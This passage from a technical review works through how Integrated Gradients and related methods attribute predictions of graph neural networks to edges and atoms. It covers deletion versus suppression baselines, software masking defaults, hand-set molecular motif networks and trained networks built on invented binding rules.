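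Di Mauro and colleagues illustrate the difference with a node $v$ that receives messages from three neighbours. Each message has weight 1/3, and the example leaves out the node's edge to itself. Deleting two of the incoming arcs leaves $v$ with one neighbour, whose message then gets weight 1, whereas suppressing the same two arcs keeps that message's weight at 1/3.

If the three messages are 1, 2 and 3, their mean at $v$ is 2. When we remove the arcs that carry 1 and 2, deletion raises the mean to 3, while suppression lowers it to 1. The estimated effect of the two arcs therefore has opposite signs under the two methods.

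### When the two removals agree

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that deletion and suppression give the same output, for any weights and any set of removed edges, if every layer meets two conditions:

- The aggregator absorbs zeros, which means that adding zero messages never changes its result. A sum does this. A mean does not, because each zero increases the number it divides by.
- The coefficients on the surviving messages do not depend on which other edges exist. GIN's coefficients are always 1, so they qualify, but degree normalisation and attention weights do not.

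The proof goes layer by layer. Before the first layer, every node has its original features under both removals. Suppose the node states still agree after some number of layers. Then the surviving edges carry the same messages in the next layer. Deletion recomputes the coefficients used to combine these messages, but they stay the same by the second condition. Suppression also includes some zeros, which make no difference by the first condition. Each node therefore gets the same total and the same new state. After the last layer the readout also agrees, since neither operation removes any nodes.

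For a GIN, the analyst therefore doesn't have to choose between deletion and suppression. The path network also sums its messages with coefficients of 1, so its edge scores of 9 are the same under both.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, a layer might multiply each message by the node's current number of incoming edges and then average the results. This layer breaks both conditions, but the multiplication cancels the division, so both removals leave the sum of the surviving messages. It is also not always clear which condition a layer breaks. One can write a mean either as an aggregator that divides by the number of messages or as a sum whose coefficients are one over that number, as in the example with three neighbours. The disagreement between the two removals is the same either way.

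For layers that sum, Di Mauro and colleagues also give an exact formula for the disagreement in the first layer. If $E$ is the set of all edges and $U$ the set of removed ones, the totals that node $v$ collects under deletion and suppression differ by

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{(u,v)\in E\setminus U}\big[c_{uv}(E\setminus U) - c_{uv}(E)\big]\,\psi(x_u,x_v).$$

The sum runs only over surviving edges, because a removed edge contributes nothing under either operation. In the example, the surviving message is 3 and its coefficient differs by $1 - 1/3$ between the two operations. The totals, 3 and 1, therefore differ by 2. After the first layer, the node states also differ, so the formula no longer applies.

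A large change in coefficients does not guarantee a large gap. If two coefficients each shift by 2 and their messages are 1 and −1, the changes cancel, whereas a single shift of 1 on a message of 1 leaves a gap of 1.

To check the theory, Di Mauro and colleagues built untrained networks with random weights and tried removing every possible set of edges from one small, irregular graph. The table gives the largest difference they found between the two outputs. GATv2 is a later version of GAT, and GraphSAGE can use either a sum or a mean.

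| Network | Absorbs zeros | Coefficients independent of other edges | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | yes | yes | 0 |
| GraphSAGE with sum | yes | yes | 0 |
| GCN | yes | no | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | yes | no | 0.715 |
| GraphSAGE with mean | no | yes | 0.410 |

The two GraphSAGE networks have the same weights, so comparing them isolates the effect of the aggregator. The gap sizes depend on the random weights and the graph, so they are not evidence that GATv2 is generally more sensitive than a GCN.

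### "No edges" has two values

For an edge baseline, the important case is when every gate is closed. Consider a GCN node with three neighbours. Counting its self-loop, the node has degree 4, so its own features enter with weight $1/\sqrt{4\cdot 4} = 1/4$. If we delete the three edges to its neighbours, the degree falls to 1 and the weight rises to 1. If we suppress the three messages instead, the weight stays at 1/4. Both baselines are supposed to represent the node without its edges, but the node's own term is four times as large under deletion as under suppression. An attention layer that gives the node and its three neighbours equal scores produces the same two weights.

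This can change the sign of the attributions. Suppose the node's feature is 1, each neighbour's feature is 0.5, and the neighbours have no other edges. Each neighbour then has degree 2, and its message has weight $1/\sqrt{8} \approx 0.35$.

| State of the three edges | Weight of own feature | Total collected | Share of each edge under IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.25 | 0.78 | |
| All deleted | 1 | 1 | −0.07 |
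| All suppressed | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The edges lower the total compared with deletion, because they dilute the node's own feature with smaller values, but raise it compared with suppression, because each one adds a positive message. Both sets of scores satisfy completeness, so an analyst can't decide which baseline to use by checking the sum.

Di Mauro and colleagues consider neither operation correct in general. Deletion suits questions about a relation that might not have existed, such as a missing bond, while suppression suits questions about what the network passes along a bond that stays in place. But deletion can produce chemically implausible molecules, and suppression can produce internal computations that never occurred in training.

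### A zero edge weight in software

A theorem in *COMBINEX* (Giorgi, Silvestri and Tolomei, 2025) seems to contradict this. The paper presents a method for finding small changes to features and edges that would change a network's prediction. It proves that setting an edge's weight to zero in a GCN is equivalent to removing the edge, which appears to rule out a second kind of zero.

The theorem is correct for the layer Giorgi and colleagues use, because the weight acts before normalisation. In PyTorch Geometric, a software library for graph networks, the GCN layer computes a node's degree as 1 plus the sum of its edge weights, so a weight of zero lowers the degree exactly as deletion would. In their proof, they mainly stress that both operations remove the edge's contribution. Message suppression does that too, so the theorem depends on the layer recomputing the degrees.

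Giorgi and colleagues are more cautious about Chebyshev layers, which apply a polynomial to a matrix built from the degrees and edge weights. They argue that setting an edge's weight to zero may not be equivalent to deleting the edge when the polynomial has a higher degree, because information can still travel along other paths. But those paths also remain after deletion. A zero weight and a missing edge give the same matrix, so any polynomial of that matrix should also be the same.

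PyTorch Geometric's explanation tools multiply each message by a mask after the GCN layer has normalised it, according to *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing*. Self-loops always keep a mask value of 1. For the node with three neighbours, setting all three edge masks to zero therefore leaves its self-loop weight at 1/4, while setting the three edge weights to zero in the same library makes it 1.

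IG on edges uses these masks. PyTorch Geometric's *captum.py* passes a mask of ones to Captum, a library of attribution methods, as the input to explain. If the user gives no baseline, Captum's *Integrated Gradients* uses zero, so the default edge baseline is a graph with every message suppressed. The same code can also pass the node features with the mask, which gives the joint calculation that split the path's 21 into 9 and 12.

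Even setting an edge weight to zero does not always delete the edge. The GCN layer has an option to skip normalisation, for example when the user has already normalised the weights. Setting one of those weights to zero then suppresses a message, because the layer does not recompute the other weights. With another option, the layer stores the normalised weights from its first run and reuses them, so later changes to the edge weights have no effect.

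### Edges that are absent from the graph

If we apply IG to the adjacency matrix $A$ with an all-zero baseline, each entry's attribution contains the factor $A_{ij} - 0$. This factor is 0 for two nodes without an edge between them, so the missing edge gets no credit, however much adding it would change the output. Zero-valued features get no credit for the same reason.

*Interpreting nodes and edges with saliency maps in GCN*, a tutorial for another library, StellarGraph, shows how much this leaves out. It explains the classification of one paper in Cora, a network of 2,708 scientific papers joined by citations. The resulting matrix has more than 7 million entries, of which 210 are nonzero, one for each edge within reach of the two-layer GCN. The tutorial treats this match as a sanity check, which is reasonable for edges that exist, but a paper's classification may also depend on which papers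 it does not cite.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, needed scores for missing edges because they were looking for small changes to a graph that would make a GCN misclassify a node. Such an attack can add edges as well as remove them. For removals they used an all-zero adjacency matrix as the baseline, and for additions an all-ones matrix, in which every node has an edge to every other. In simplified form, their scores are

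$$\begin{aligned}\text{removing an edge:}\quad & (A_{ij}-0)\times \text{average gradient},\\ \text{adding an edge:}\quad & (1-A_{ij})\times \text{average gradient}.\end{aligned}$$

The factor $1-A_{ij}$ is 0 for existing edges and 1 for missing ones, so existing edges, rather than missing ones, now always get a score of 0. Ordinary IG would have the factor $A_{ij}-1$. Wu and colleagues reversed the sign so that a positive score means adding the edge should raise the output.

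For three nodes, the all-ones baseline is the triangle. If we explain the path with all features at 1, the input differs from this baseline only in the missing third edge. Ordinary IG gives that edge the whole difference, $24 - 36 = -12$, and gives the two existing edges 0. With the all-zero baseline, the existing edges got 9 each and the missing one got 0. The two sets of scores can't be compared directly, because each adds up to the difference from a different baseline graph.

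An all-ones baseline, which connects every pair of nodes, is also a strange input for most networks. In a GCN, every node then receives the same average of all the features and so gets the same prediction. In a molecule, the baseline would put a bond between every pair of atoms.

Wu and colleagues compared their scores with the effect of removing edges one at a time. In a plot of one node's surroundings, IG with 20 points closely matched these effects, while the plain gradient marked almost every edge as important. They also compared attacks on 100 random nodes in each of three datasets. The GCN classified 4% to 6% of the nodes correctly after attacks guided by plain gradients, and 0% to 1% after attacks guided by IG. This suggests that IG scores are useful for choosing changes, but the attacks could also change features, so they didn't test the all-ones baseline separately. Wu and colleagues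 found that attacks tended to add edges more often than remove them, so a method that ignores missing edges would overlook many of the changes that matter.

### Gradients and the removal of one edge

Removing edges one at a time needs no line of intermediate graphs, but it requires a separate run of the network for every edge. Computing the gradient with respect to each edge's weight takes much less computation, since one calculation covers all edges. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) proves when the two methods agree, mostly for linear networks that sum messages and have no biases.

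With one such layer, the output is a sum of separate messages, so the gradient, the effect of removing the edge and the IG score all equal the edge's message. With more layers, these three quantities can differ even though the network is linear in its features, because the same edge appears in every layer and its weight can be multiplied by itself.

The path network shows this, since its ReLUs have no effect here. With all features at 1 and gates $g_1$ and $g_2$ on the two edges, the output is

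$$6 + 6g_1 + 6g_2 + 2g_1^2 + 2g_2^2 + 2g_1g_2 .$$

For each edge, the gradient at the intact graph is 12, removing that edge alone lowers the output by 10, and the IG score is 9. Removing both edges lowers the output by 18, and only the IG scores add up to that total.

He and colleagues restore the agreement by giving each edge a separate weight in each layer. Any route from an input feature to the output uses exactly one edge per layer, counting a node's edge to itself, so the output is linear in the weights of any single layer. The gradient with respect to an edge's weight in a layer therefore equals the effect of removing the edge from that layer, and removing several edges from the same layer changes the output by the sum of their scores. In the path network, an edge scores 5 in the first layer and 7 in the second. Removing it from both lowers the output by 10, not 12, because routes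 that use the edge in both layers contribute to both scores.

The proof does not hold for networks whose ReLUs switch on and off. He and colleagues extend the result to an average over random activations by assuming that each ReLU is active independently and with the same probability, a strong assumption for a trained network. But they found that gradients and removal in single layers gave very similar scores for a trained four-layer network on a synthetic task.

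When an edge has one weight for the whole network, the gradient at the intact graph can be misleading. He and colleagues trained GCNs, GATs and GINs on eight datasets and gradually lowered the edge weights from 1 to 0. Few gradients changed sign in node classification, but almost all did in graph classification, which included molecules. An edge whose gradient is positive at weight 1 may therefore lower the output over part of the range, which is a good reason to use gradients along the whole line, as IG does, or to remove the edge outright. EiG-Search, which scores edges with what it calls a linear gradient, removes the edge. He and colleagues prove that, with a baseline weight of zero, its score for a single edge equals the effect of removing that edge in any network.

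These results assume a plain sum, for which deletion and suppression are the same. In a GCN, the gradient, edge removal and IG agree within a layer only if the weight multiplies the normalised message. For one edge of the node with three neighbours, all three give 0.18 when the gate acts on the message. When the gate acts before normalisation, the gradient is 0.004, deletion gives 0.04 and IG gives −0.07. Deletion and IG differ in sign because deleting one edge lowers the node's total from 0.78 to 0.74, while deleting all three raises it to 1.

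## Networks with hand-set weights

Testing a zero baseline on an actual network requires knowing which parts of the input the network uses. If IG highlights an atom outside the chemical group that a trained network is supposed to detect, either IG is wrong or the network has learned a shortcut involving that atom. Matuszek and colleagues ruled out shortcuts by choosing every weight themselves. Each of their 14 networks detects one motif, a small arrangement of atoms such as an aldehyde group, in real molecules. *A True-to-the-Model Axiomatic Benchmark for Graph-Based Explainers* (Monti et al., 2024) had already used this approach with networks that classify single nodes.

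The correct explanation for a molecule consists of all atoms in all copies of the motif, including neighbours that must be present but can be any element. Matuszek and colleagues tested each network on more than five million molecules without its motif and on up to five million with it, and found no errors. None of the motifs contains a ring, because standard message passing cannot detect rings in general.

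### Why a blank atom counts as absent

Each atom other than hydrogen is a node. Its features are a one-hot code for the element and another for the number of attached hydrogens, and each bond has a one-hot code for its type. The message from atom $u$ to atom $v$ is

$$m_{uv} = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_u^\top W_{\text{from}})\odot \mathrm{ReLU}(h_v^\top W_{\text{to}})\odot \mathrm{ReLU}(e_{uv}^\top W_e),$$

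where $e_{uv}$ holds the bond's features and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. An entry of the message is positive only if the sender, the receiver and the bond all fit, for example a carbon, a nitrogen and a single bond. The receiver adds up its messages and a bias $b$:

$$h_v^{\text{new}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b+\sum_u m_{uv}\Big).$$

The bias sets the minimum number of neighbours that must each send a 1 for an entry to be positive. With a bias of −3, the minimum is four.

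A blank atom neither sends nor receives messages in these networks, because its factor in each product is $\mathrm{ReLU}(0)=0$. Its new state is $\mathrm{ReLU}(b)$, which is 0 unless $b$ is positive. If the new state is 0, the atom enters the next layer blank again, and the same argument applies up to the last layer. The atom adds only zeros to its neighbours' sums and so leaves them unchanged, as in the proof by Di Mauro and colleagues.

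It remains to check the readout. Let $p_v$ be the product of all entries in atom $v$'s final state, which is positive only if the atom meets every requirement. Matuszek and colleagues tried two readouts:

$$r_1=\max_v p_v,\qquad r_2=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1-\prod_v \mathrm{ReLU}(1-p_v)\Big).$$

A blank atom has $p_v=0$, so it cannot raise the maximum in $r_1$ and multiplies the product in $r_2$ by 1. Both outputs are the same as if the atom were absent.

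The edges stay in place at the zero baseline but carry no signal, so this is the most favourable case for the baseline. The fragment left after masking an atom may still be chemically odd, because the atom's neighbours keep their old hydrogen counts.

A single positive bias is enough to invalidate the argument. Matuszek and colleagues designed an extra network to confuse a different explanation method. In that network, a bias of 1 in the second layer gives every atom a positive entry, including blank ones.

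### Results under the two readouts

The zero baseline here covers both atom and bond features, but Matuszek and colleagues evaluated only the atoms. They scored each atom by adding up the absolute values of its features' attributions, so the atom scores need not sum to the output. A single message, for example, is a product of three factors that rise together from 0 to 1, and IG gives each factor $\int_0^1\alpha^2\,d\alpha = 1/3$. The atom scores leave out the bond's third, but a neighbour that may be of any element still gets a third, because without its features there would be no message.

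AUROC measures the ranking of atoms. It is the probability that a randomly chosen motif atom scores higher than a randomly chosen atom outside the motif, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and chance is 0.5. The table gives means over the 14 networks.

| Method | Readout $r_1$ | Readout $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Input times gradient | 0.971 | 0.500 |
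| Baseline Shapley, estimated from 100 random orders | 0.987 | 0.989 |

With $r_1$, the gradient passes through only the atom with the largest $p_v$. If a molecule contains the motif twice, IG can give credit to one copy and none to the other. Only one of the 14 networks had perfect IG rankings throughout, compared with 11 under $r_2$. This weakness comes from taking the maximum, not from using zero as the baseline.

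For a molecule with one copy of the motif, $r_2$ reduces to $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-p)$, the function that Sundararajan and colleagues used to show how a gradient can miss a contribution. The output is flat at 1 for the intact molecule, so the gradient is zero and input times gradient does no better than chance, while IG still works.

Under $r_2$, IG ranked the atoms perfectly in all but 214 of the 99,029 molecules that contained a motif. A zero baseline thus works very well when zero really means absence. Because every weight is known, one can trace the remaining errors to their source.

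### Partly present atoms

Of the 214 errors, 173 come from a single network, whose motif, Pattern 4, is an ester with a chain that ends in a nitrogen carrying two ethyl groups. IG's ranking was imperfect for 15% of the molecules that contained this motif.

In the example that Matuszek and colleagues trace, the nitrogen has four carbon neighbours, the three that the motif needs and a methyl group outside the motif. The fourth carbon would increase the count and could cause false positives in later layers, so the network handles nitrogens with three and four carbon neighbours in separate circuits. One unit detects nitrogens with at least four carbon neighbours and, when active, switches off the circuit for three.

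At position $\alpha$ on the line from the baseline to the input, every feature equals $\alpha$ times its actual value. A message from a carbon to the nitrogen is then $\alpha\cdot\alpha\cdot\alpha=\alpha^3$, with one factor each for the carbon, the nitrogen and the bond. The nitrogen receives four such messages, and the bias is −3, so the unit's value is

$$c(\alpha)=\mathrm{ReLU}(4\alpha^3-3).$$

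It stays at 0 until $\alpha^3=3/4$, or $\alpha\approx 0.909$, then rises steeply to 0.65 at $\alpha=0.97$ and 1 at $\alpha=1$.

To find the methyl group's part in this, let its carbon feature be $t$ and keep everything else at $\alpha$. The unit's value becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(3\alpha^3+\alpha^2t-3)$, whose derivative with respect to $t$ is $\alpha^2$ wherever the unit is on. If we apply IG to this unit alone, the methyl carbon gets

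$$\int_{0.909}^{1}\alpha^2\,d\alpha=\frac{1-3/4}{3}=\frac1{12}.$$

Each of the three motif carbons gets 1/12. The nitrogen gets 1/3, and the four bonds together get 1/3, for a total of 1.

The methyl group's effect then passes through the later layers to the output. Those layers have their own thresholds, so the gradient for the methyl carbon jumps only at about $\alpha=0.96$ and peaks near 0.98. In the final ranking, this carbon is above two atoms in the motif.

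Blanking the methyl carbon completely would not change the prediction, because the nitrogen would then have three carbons and the three-carbon circuit would take over. The prediction fails when the methyl group is partly present and the other atoms are intact. A weak methyl signal can switch off the three-carbon circuit without activating the four-carbon one, so the output drops to 0. Real molecules don't contain partly present atoms, but the inputs along IG's line are made up of them.

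Matuszek and colleagues call IG unfaithful to the network here, which is fair if the scores should identify the atoms the answer depends on. But the methyl score has some basis, since the prediction for the intact molecule goes through the four-carbon circuit, which needs the methyl group.

The zero baseline does not cause this error. Baseline Shapley can use the same baseline while including each atom either fully or not at all. If the network classifies fragments as accurately as molecules, adding an atom from outside the motif never changes the output, so that atom's exact Baseline Shapley score is 0. The sampled estimate, however, was perfect for only 60 of 100 Pattern 4 molecules. Matuszek and colleagues found that sampling more orders improved the results, particularly for large motifs, so sampling error appears to explain much of the shortfall.

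IG also misranked atoms in two of the 31 molecules with a motif called Pattern 5. In one, a carbon in a six-membered ring outranked atoms of the motif, although changing that carbon from blank to fully present, with the rest of the molecule intact, never altered the prediction. Along IG's straight path from the all-zero baseline, however, all signals are weak at first. Near the point where the output starts to rise, this carbon strengthened a signal in the motif, which raised the output for a short stretch of the path.

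Researchers already knew from other kinds of network that the line itself can distort IG. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani et al., 2020) studied how gradients from the flat part of the line affect the scores. For images, *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov et al., 2021) showed that a straight line can pick up noise from gradients that have little to do with the change in output, and proposed a path that adapts to the model.

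### The same predictions with different scores

Matuszek and colleagues then used what they had learned to design a network on which IG does badly. They started from the network for Pattern 12, the aldehyde group, in which a carbon has one hydrogen, a double bond to an oxygen and a single bond to some other atom. The original network needs only one layer, and IG's rankings under $r_2$ were perfect for all 9,999 molecules tested.

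The altered network has six layers. Its first layer adds an entry that is positive for every atom with a neighbour. The next four layers pass the motif's signals along, each multiplying an atom's signal by this extra entry from its neighbours. Every atom in a connected molecule of two or more atoms has a positive entry, so these multiplications never change a prediction, but they make the size of the signals depend on surrounding atoms. IG's rankings were now perfect for only 7.60% of molecules. The mean AUROC was still 0.97, so most motif atoms remained above most others, but some credit went to atoms that were not needed for the prediction.

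A smaller example, constructed here for illustration, shows how this happens. Let $a$, $o$ and $n$ be 1 if the aldehyde carbon, its oxygen and some neighbour outside the motif are present, and 0 if they are absent. Consider

$$f=\min(1,\;a\,o),\qquad g=\min\big(1,\;a\,o\,(o+n)\big).$$

The two functions agree whenever all inputs are 0 or 1. If $o$ is 1, the bracket is at least 1 and the minimum removes any excess. With all three inputs at 1 and a zero baseline, IG on $f$ attributes 1/2 to the carbon, 1/2 to the oxygen and 0 to the neighbour.

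For $g$, the output on the line is $2\alpha^3$ until $\alpha^3=1/2$, and 1 after that. The gradient with respect to $n$ is $a\,o=\alpha^2$ on the rising part, so the neighbour gets 1/6. The carbon gets 1/3 and the oxygen 1/2. For both functions, Baseline Shapley gives the carbon and the oxygen 1/2 each and the neighbour 0, because it evaluates the functions only at inputs of 0 or 1.

The altered Pattern 12 network has no positive biases. Blank atoms are still equivalent to absent ones, the output at the baseline is still 0, and the scores of all features together still satisfy completeness, so the usual checks on a baseline would not reveal the problem. The scores differ here because the two networks have different outputs between the baseline and the input, whereas in the earlier example of two networks that count oxygens, they differed because the outputs at the baseline were different.

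### A network in which zero means oxygen

The gated messages are unusual, so Matuszek and colleagues built another network from a standard layer, GINEConv, a GIN that also takes bond features. The network predicts whether a molecule contains both a carbonyl group (a carbon double-bonded to oxygen) and a fluorine bonded to another atom. It made no errors on about a million molecules.

The network first turns each atom and bond into an embedding of five numbers.

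| Atom or bond | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Carbon | (0, 0, −10, 1, 0) |
| Oxygen | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Fluorine | (1, −1, −10, 0, 0) |
| Double bond | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Any other atom or bond | (0, 0, 0, −10, 0) |

Each atom then collects

$$a_v=x_v+\sum_u\mathrm{ReLU}(x_u+e_{uv}),$$

where $x$ and $e$ are the embeddings of atoms and bonds. Two units act on the result. The carbonyl unit is $\tanh(a_3+a_4+a_5-1)$ and the fluorine unit is $\tanh(a_1+a_2)$, where the subscripts refer to the five positions in $a_v$. The readout takes the maximum of each unit over all atoms, adds the two maxima and subtracts 1.51. A sigmoid function turns the result into a probability.

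An oxygen with a double bond to a carbon collects (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), so the carbonyl unit gives $\tanh(1)\approx0.76$. If the bond is single, its −10 cancels the carbon's signal. Carbons and fluorines cannot activate this unit because their embeddings contain a −10. Fluorine sends (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) to its neighbour, where the fluorine unit also gives 0.76. At the fluorine itself, the 1 and −1 cancel. When a molecule has both groups, the total of 1.523 is just above 1.51, so the probability is just above 0.5.

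Setting an atom's input features to zero gives an embedding of zeros, which is also how this network represents oxygen. At the zero baseline, the network therefore represents every atom as oxygen. Every message is $\mathrm{ReLU}(0)=0$, and the output before the sigmoid is $\tanh(-1)+0-1.51\approx-2.27$, which gives a probability of 0.09. This value is the same for every molecule, so the baseline looks acceptable when judged by its output alone.

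The scores for a small molecule, 2-fluoropropanal (CH₃–CHF–CH=O), can be worked out by hand from the published weights. Before the sigmoid, the output rises by 2.28, from −2.27 to 0.01. On IG's line, the carbonyl unit at the oxygen is $\tanh(2\alpha-1)$, with one $\alpha$ from the carbonyl carbon and the other from the double bond, so each gets half of the unit's rise of 1.52, or 0.76. The fluorine unit at the neighbouring carbon is $\tanh(\alpha)$, and the fluorine gets its whole rise of 0.76. The last column of the table describes an alternative discussed below.

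| Atom | Does the network need it? | IG on features | IG on edges, added up at each atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl carbon | no | 0 | 0 |
| Carbon next to fluorine | yes | 0 | 0.76 |
| Fluorine | yes | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Carbonyl carbon | yes | 0.76 | 1.52 |
| Oxygen | yes | 0 | 1.52 |

Two atoms the network needs are tied with the irrelevant methyl carbon, so the AUROC is 0.75. In the test by Matuszek and colleagues, IG had a mean AUROC of 0.7077 and produced no perfect rankings in 9,999 molecules. Molecules with several carbonyl groups may have lowered the mean, because this readout also uses maxima.

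The oxygen gets zero attribution because its embedding equals the all-zero baseline, so masking doesn't change it. This is an example of the blind spot for features that equal their baseline value. Baseline Shapley has the same problem when it uses zeros, and its sampled version was not perfect for any of 100 molecules, with a mean AUROC of 0.6494. With a carbon as the baseline, the oxygen would get credit, because the carbon's −10 would switch off the carbonyl unit at that position.

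Changing the baseline does not help for the carbon next to fluorine. Its features change along the line, but they do not affect the fluorine unit. The first two numbers in every element's embedding add up to 0, so the unit would give the same value if this atom were a nitrogen or an oxygen. The network needs an atom of any type there to receive the fluorine's message. A method that compares only feature values cannot represent this dependence on the atom's presence.

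Plain gradients had the highest mean AUROC on this network, 0.7884, and produced the only three perfect rankings. The method gives the oxygen a score because the entries for other elements in its one-hot code have nonzero gradients, even though those entries are 0. Matuszek and colleagues regard this as accidental. Plain gradients also miss the carbon next to fluorine.

### Separate remedies

For the oxygen, Matuszek and colleagues suggest applying IG to the embeddings and choosing a different baseline for that atom. Using the embeddings is not enough on its own. *MolLedger* (2026), for example, applies IG to a trained molecular network along a line that starts from all-zero atom embeddings and keeps the molecule's structure. In the fluorine and carbonyl network, oxygen's embedding is also all zeros, so it would not change along that line.

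For the carbon next to fluorine, they suggest masking the connections. One can test this on 2-fluoropropanal by putting a gate on each edge, as described in the previous section, and leaving the features alone. Opening the gates raises the fluorine unit from 0 to 0.76 and the carbonyl unit from −0.76 to 0.76. The carbon–fluorine bond therefore gets 0.76, the carbon–oxygen bond gets 1.52, and the two carbon–carbon bonds get 0. If each atom's score is the sum over its bonds, all four necessary atoms, including the oxygen, rank above the methyl carbon. GINEConv sums its messages with coefficients of 1, so it makes no difference whether closing a gate means deletion or suppression.

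Setting the bond's features to zero would not have the same effect, because the fluorine's message is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_u+e_{uv})$, and its first entry remains 1 when $e_{uv}$ is zero. In the 14 main networks, which use gated messages, setting a bond's features to zero blocks the whole message.

Edge scores can also be wrong. In *A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers*, Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson (2025) set the weights of a network so that it classifies a node by the majority label among its neighbours, over two rounds. They counted an edge as important if it belonged to some minimal set of edges whose removal would change the prediction. On a measure that penalises false positives, IG's edge rankings scored 99.5 and 98.8 out of 100 on two sparse citation networks, but 92.1 on a larger and denser one.

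In many of the mistakes, the explanation methods credited an edge leading into a neighbour even though the edge from that neighbour to the target had no importance. Nerini and colleagues corrected this by lowering the score of any edge whose message could go no further, which raised IG's result on the dense network to 96.9. Their networks classify single nodes, so these figures don't predict how well edge scores would work on molecules.

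Neither remedy corrects the errors for Patterns 4 and 12. Correcting them requires either a different path or a method that avoids partly present atoms, such as Baseline Shapley with whole atoms as players.

### Failure rates in trained networks

Hand-set weights can show that a failure is possible and why it occurs, but not how often it occurs in trained networks, a limit Matuszek and colleagues acknowledge repeatedly. They chose the motifs by hand, built the altered Pattern 12 network specifically to defeat IG, and represented oxygen by exact zeros, an embedding that training would be unlikely to produce. They suspect, but did not test, that errors along the line may be worse in ordinary networks, because those networks' messages let in more signals from outside the motif than gated messages do.

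A comparison outside graph networks suggests that failure rates can rise or fall when networks are trained rather than hand-set. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) paired small hand-set networks with networks trained on the same tasks and measured the mean squared error between attributions and expected scores. In a task where some features cancelled the effects of others, IG's error fell from 0.175 on the hand-set networks to 0.060 on the trained ones. In another task, where an on/off feature changed the weight of a second feature, it rose from 0.000 to 0.084.

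Lee and colleagues think the hand-set networks were harder in the first task because each cancellation took place in a single neuron, whose gradient dropped to zero, whereas training probably spread it over several neurons. Part of the error on the trained networks may also come from the networks themselves, which had not learned the tasks perfectly. Hand-set weights remove this uncertainty, but it remains in any test of attribution on a trained molecular network.

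## Trained molecular networks with known labelling rules

One can also know what a network should be using, without choosing its weights by hand, by choosing the rule that labels its training data. The network learns the rule through ordinary training, and one then checks whether the attributions point to the right atoms. In *Using attribution to decode binding mechanism in neural network models for chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2019) did this with IG and a zero baseline to test whether networks that predict which molecules bind to a protein do so for the right reasons. Those reasons are often unknown for real proteins, so they invented binding rules and used them to label the molecules.

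### Sixteen invented binding rules

McCloskey and colleagues used 16 rules, each combining up to four chemical groups, from a list of ten, with "and", "or" and "not". A molecule "binds" if it satisfies the rule, for example if it contains a naphthalene (two fused benzene rings) and no primary amine (a nitrogen with two hydrogens). They took 1,200 molecules from ZINC, a public database, for every combination of groups present and absent, so a rule with two groups had 4,800. They held back about a tenth for testing. The equal numbers keep the groups in a rule from predicting one another, but a group can still be correlated with the rest of the molecule, such as the kind of ring to which an amine is usually attached.

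They trained two types of network on each rule, the network of atoms and atom pairs that Kearnes and colleagues introduced and a message-passing network from *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017). In the baseline, all atom and atom-pair features were zero. They split each pair's attribution equally between its two atoms to get one score per atom.

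### Training the network on a blank molecule

By completeness, the attributions for a molecule with a predicted binding probability of 0.97 add up to 0.97 minus the prediction for the blank molecule. McCloskey and colleagues wanted the blank prediction to be 0.5, halfway between a confident yes and a confident no, and found that they had to train the networks to produce it. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, an earlier version of the paper, give the recipe. Each batch of 99 examples held 33 real molecules and 66 copies of the blank "null molecule", half labelled 1 and half labelled 0. If the network predicts $p$ for the null molecule, the usual cross-entropy loss on those copies is

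$$-33\log p-33\log(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $p=0.5$. The trained networks did predict 0.5.

Training on blank examples is better than assuming that zero is neutral, but it has drawbacks. Two thirds of all training examples were blank, and anyone who wants to explain an existing network would have to retrain it, and would then be explaining a different network. The training also fixes the output only at the baseline. IG used 90 points on the line from the baseline to the real molecule, and the networks never trained on the partly present atoms in between.

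### Whether zero pair features remove the bonds

The pair features in Kearnes and colleagues' network record which atoms are bonded. *MoleculeNet* (2017) describes them as a replacement for the neighbour list that other graph networks use. The zero baseline removes the pair features, along with atom features that reflect structure, such as ring sizes and aromaticity.

The earlier derivation showed that some structure can remain if the network uses only nearby pairs. The standard version adds up only pairs at most two bonds apart. McCloskey and colleagues kept the published settings, so the input probably included a list of nearby pairs. They don't specify whether the null molecule had such a list.

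The second network has a similar gap. In its best-performing version, the message from atom $u$ to atom $v$ is

$$m_{uv}=A(e_{uv})\,h_u,$$

where $A$ is a small neural network that turns the edge's features into a matrix. If all features are zero, the first messages are zero too. But biases in the update step can give blank atoms nonzero states, as in the path-and-triangle network. They then send $A(0)\,h_u$, and since $A(0)$ need not be zero, an atom can again count its neighbours.

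Gilmer and colleagues also describe versions that connect every pair of atoms, where the count depends only on how many atoms the molecule has. McCloskey and colleagues don't say which version they used, so although their baseline certainly removes the bond types, it may not remove the information about which atoms are bonded.

### Accurate networks with poor attributions

To score the attributions, McCloskey and colleagues computed an AUROC for each molecule, counting the atoms in the required groups as correct. For forbidden groups, they first reversed the signs because those atoms should lower the prediction. If a molecule had several valid answers, such as two copies of the same group, they kept the highest score. The table shows some results from the 2018 version.

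| Rule | Attributions: atom-pair network | Attributions: message-passing network | Predictions: atom-pair network | Predictions: message-passing network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No primary amine | 0.97 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Naphthalene | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Naphthalene and no primary amine | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.999 | 1.0 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Primary amine and ether and phenyl | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.995 | 0.99 |

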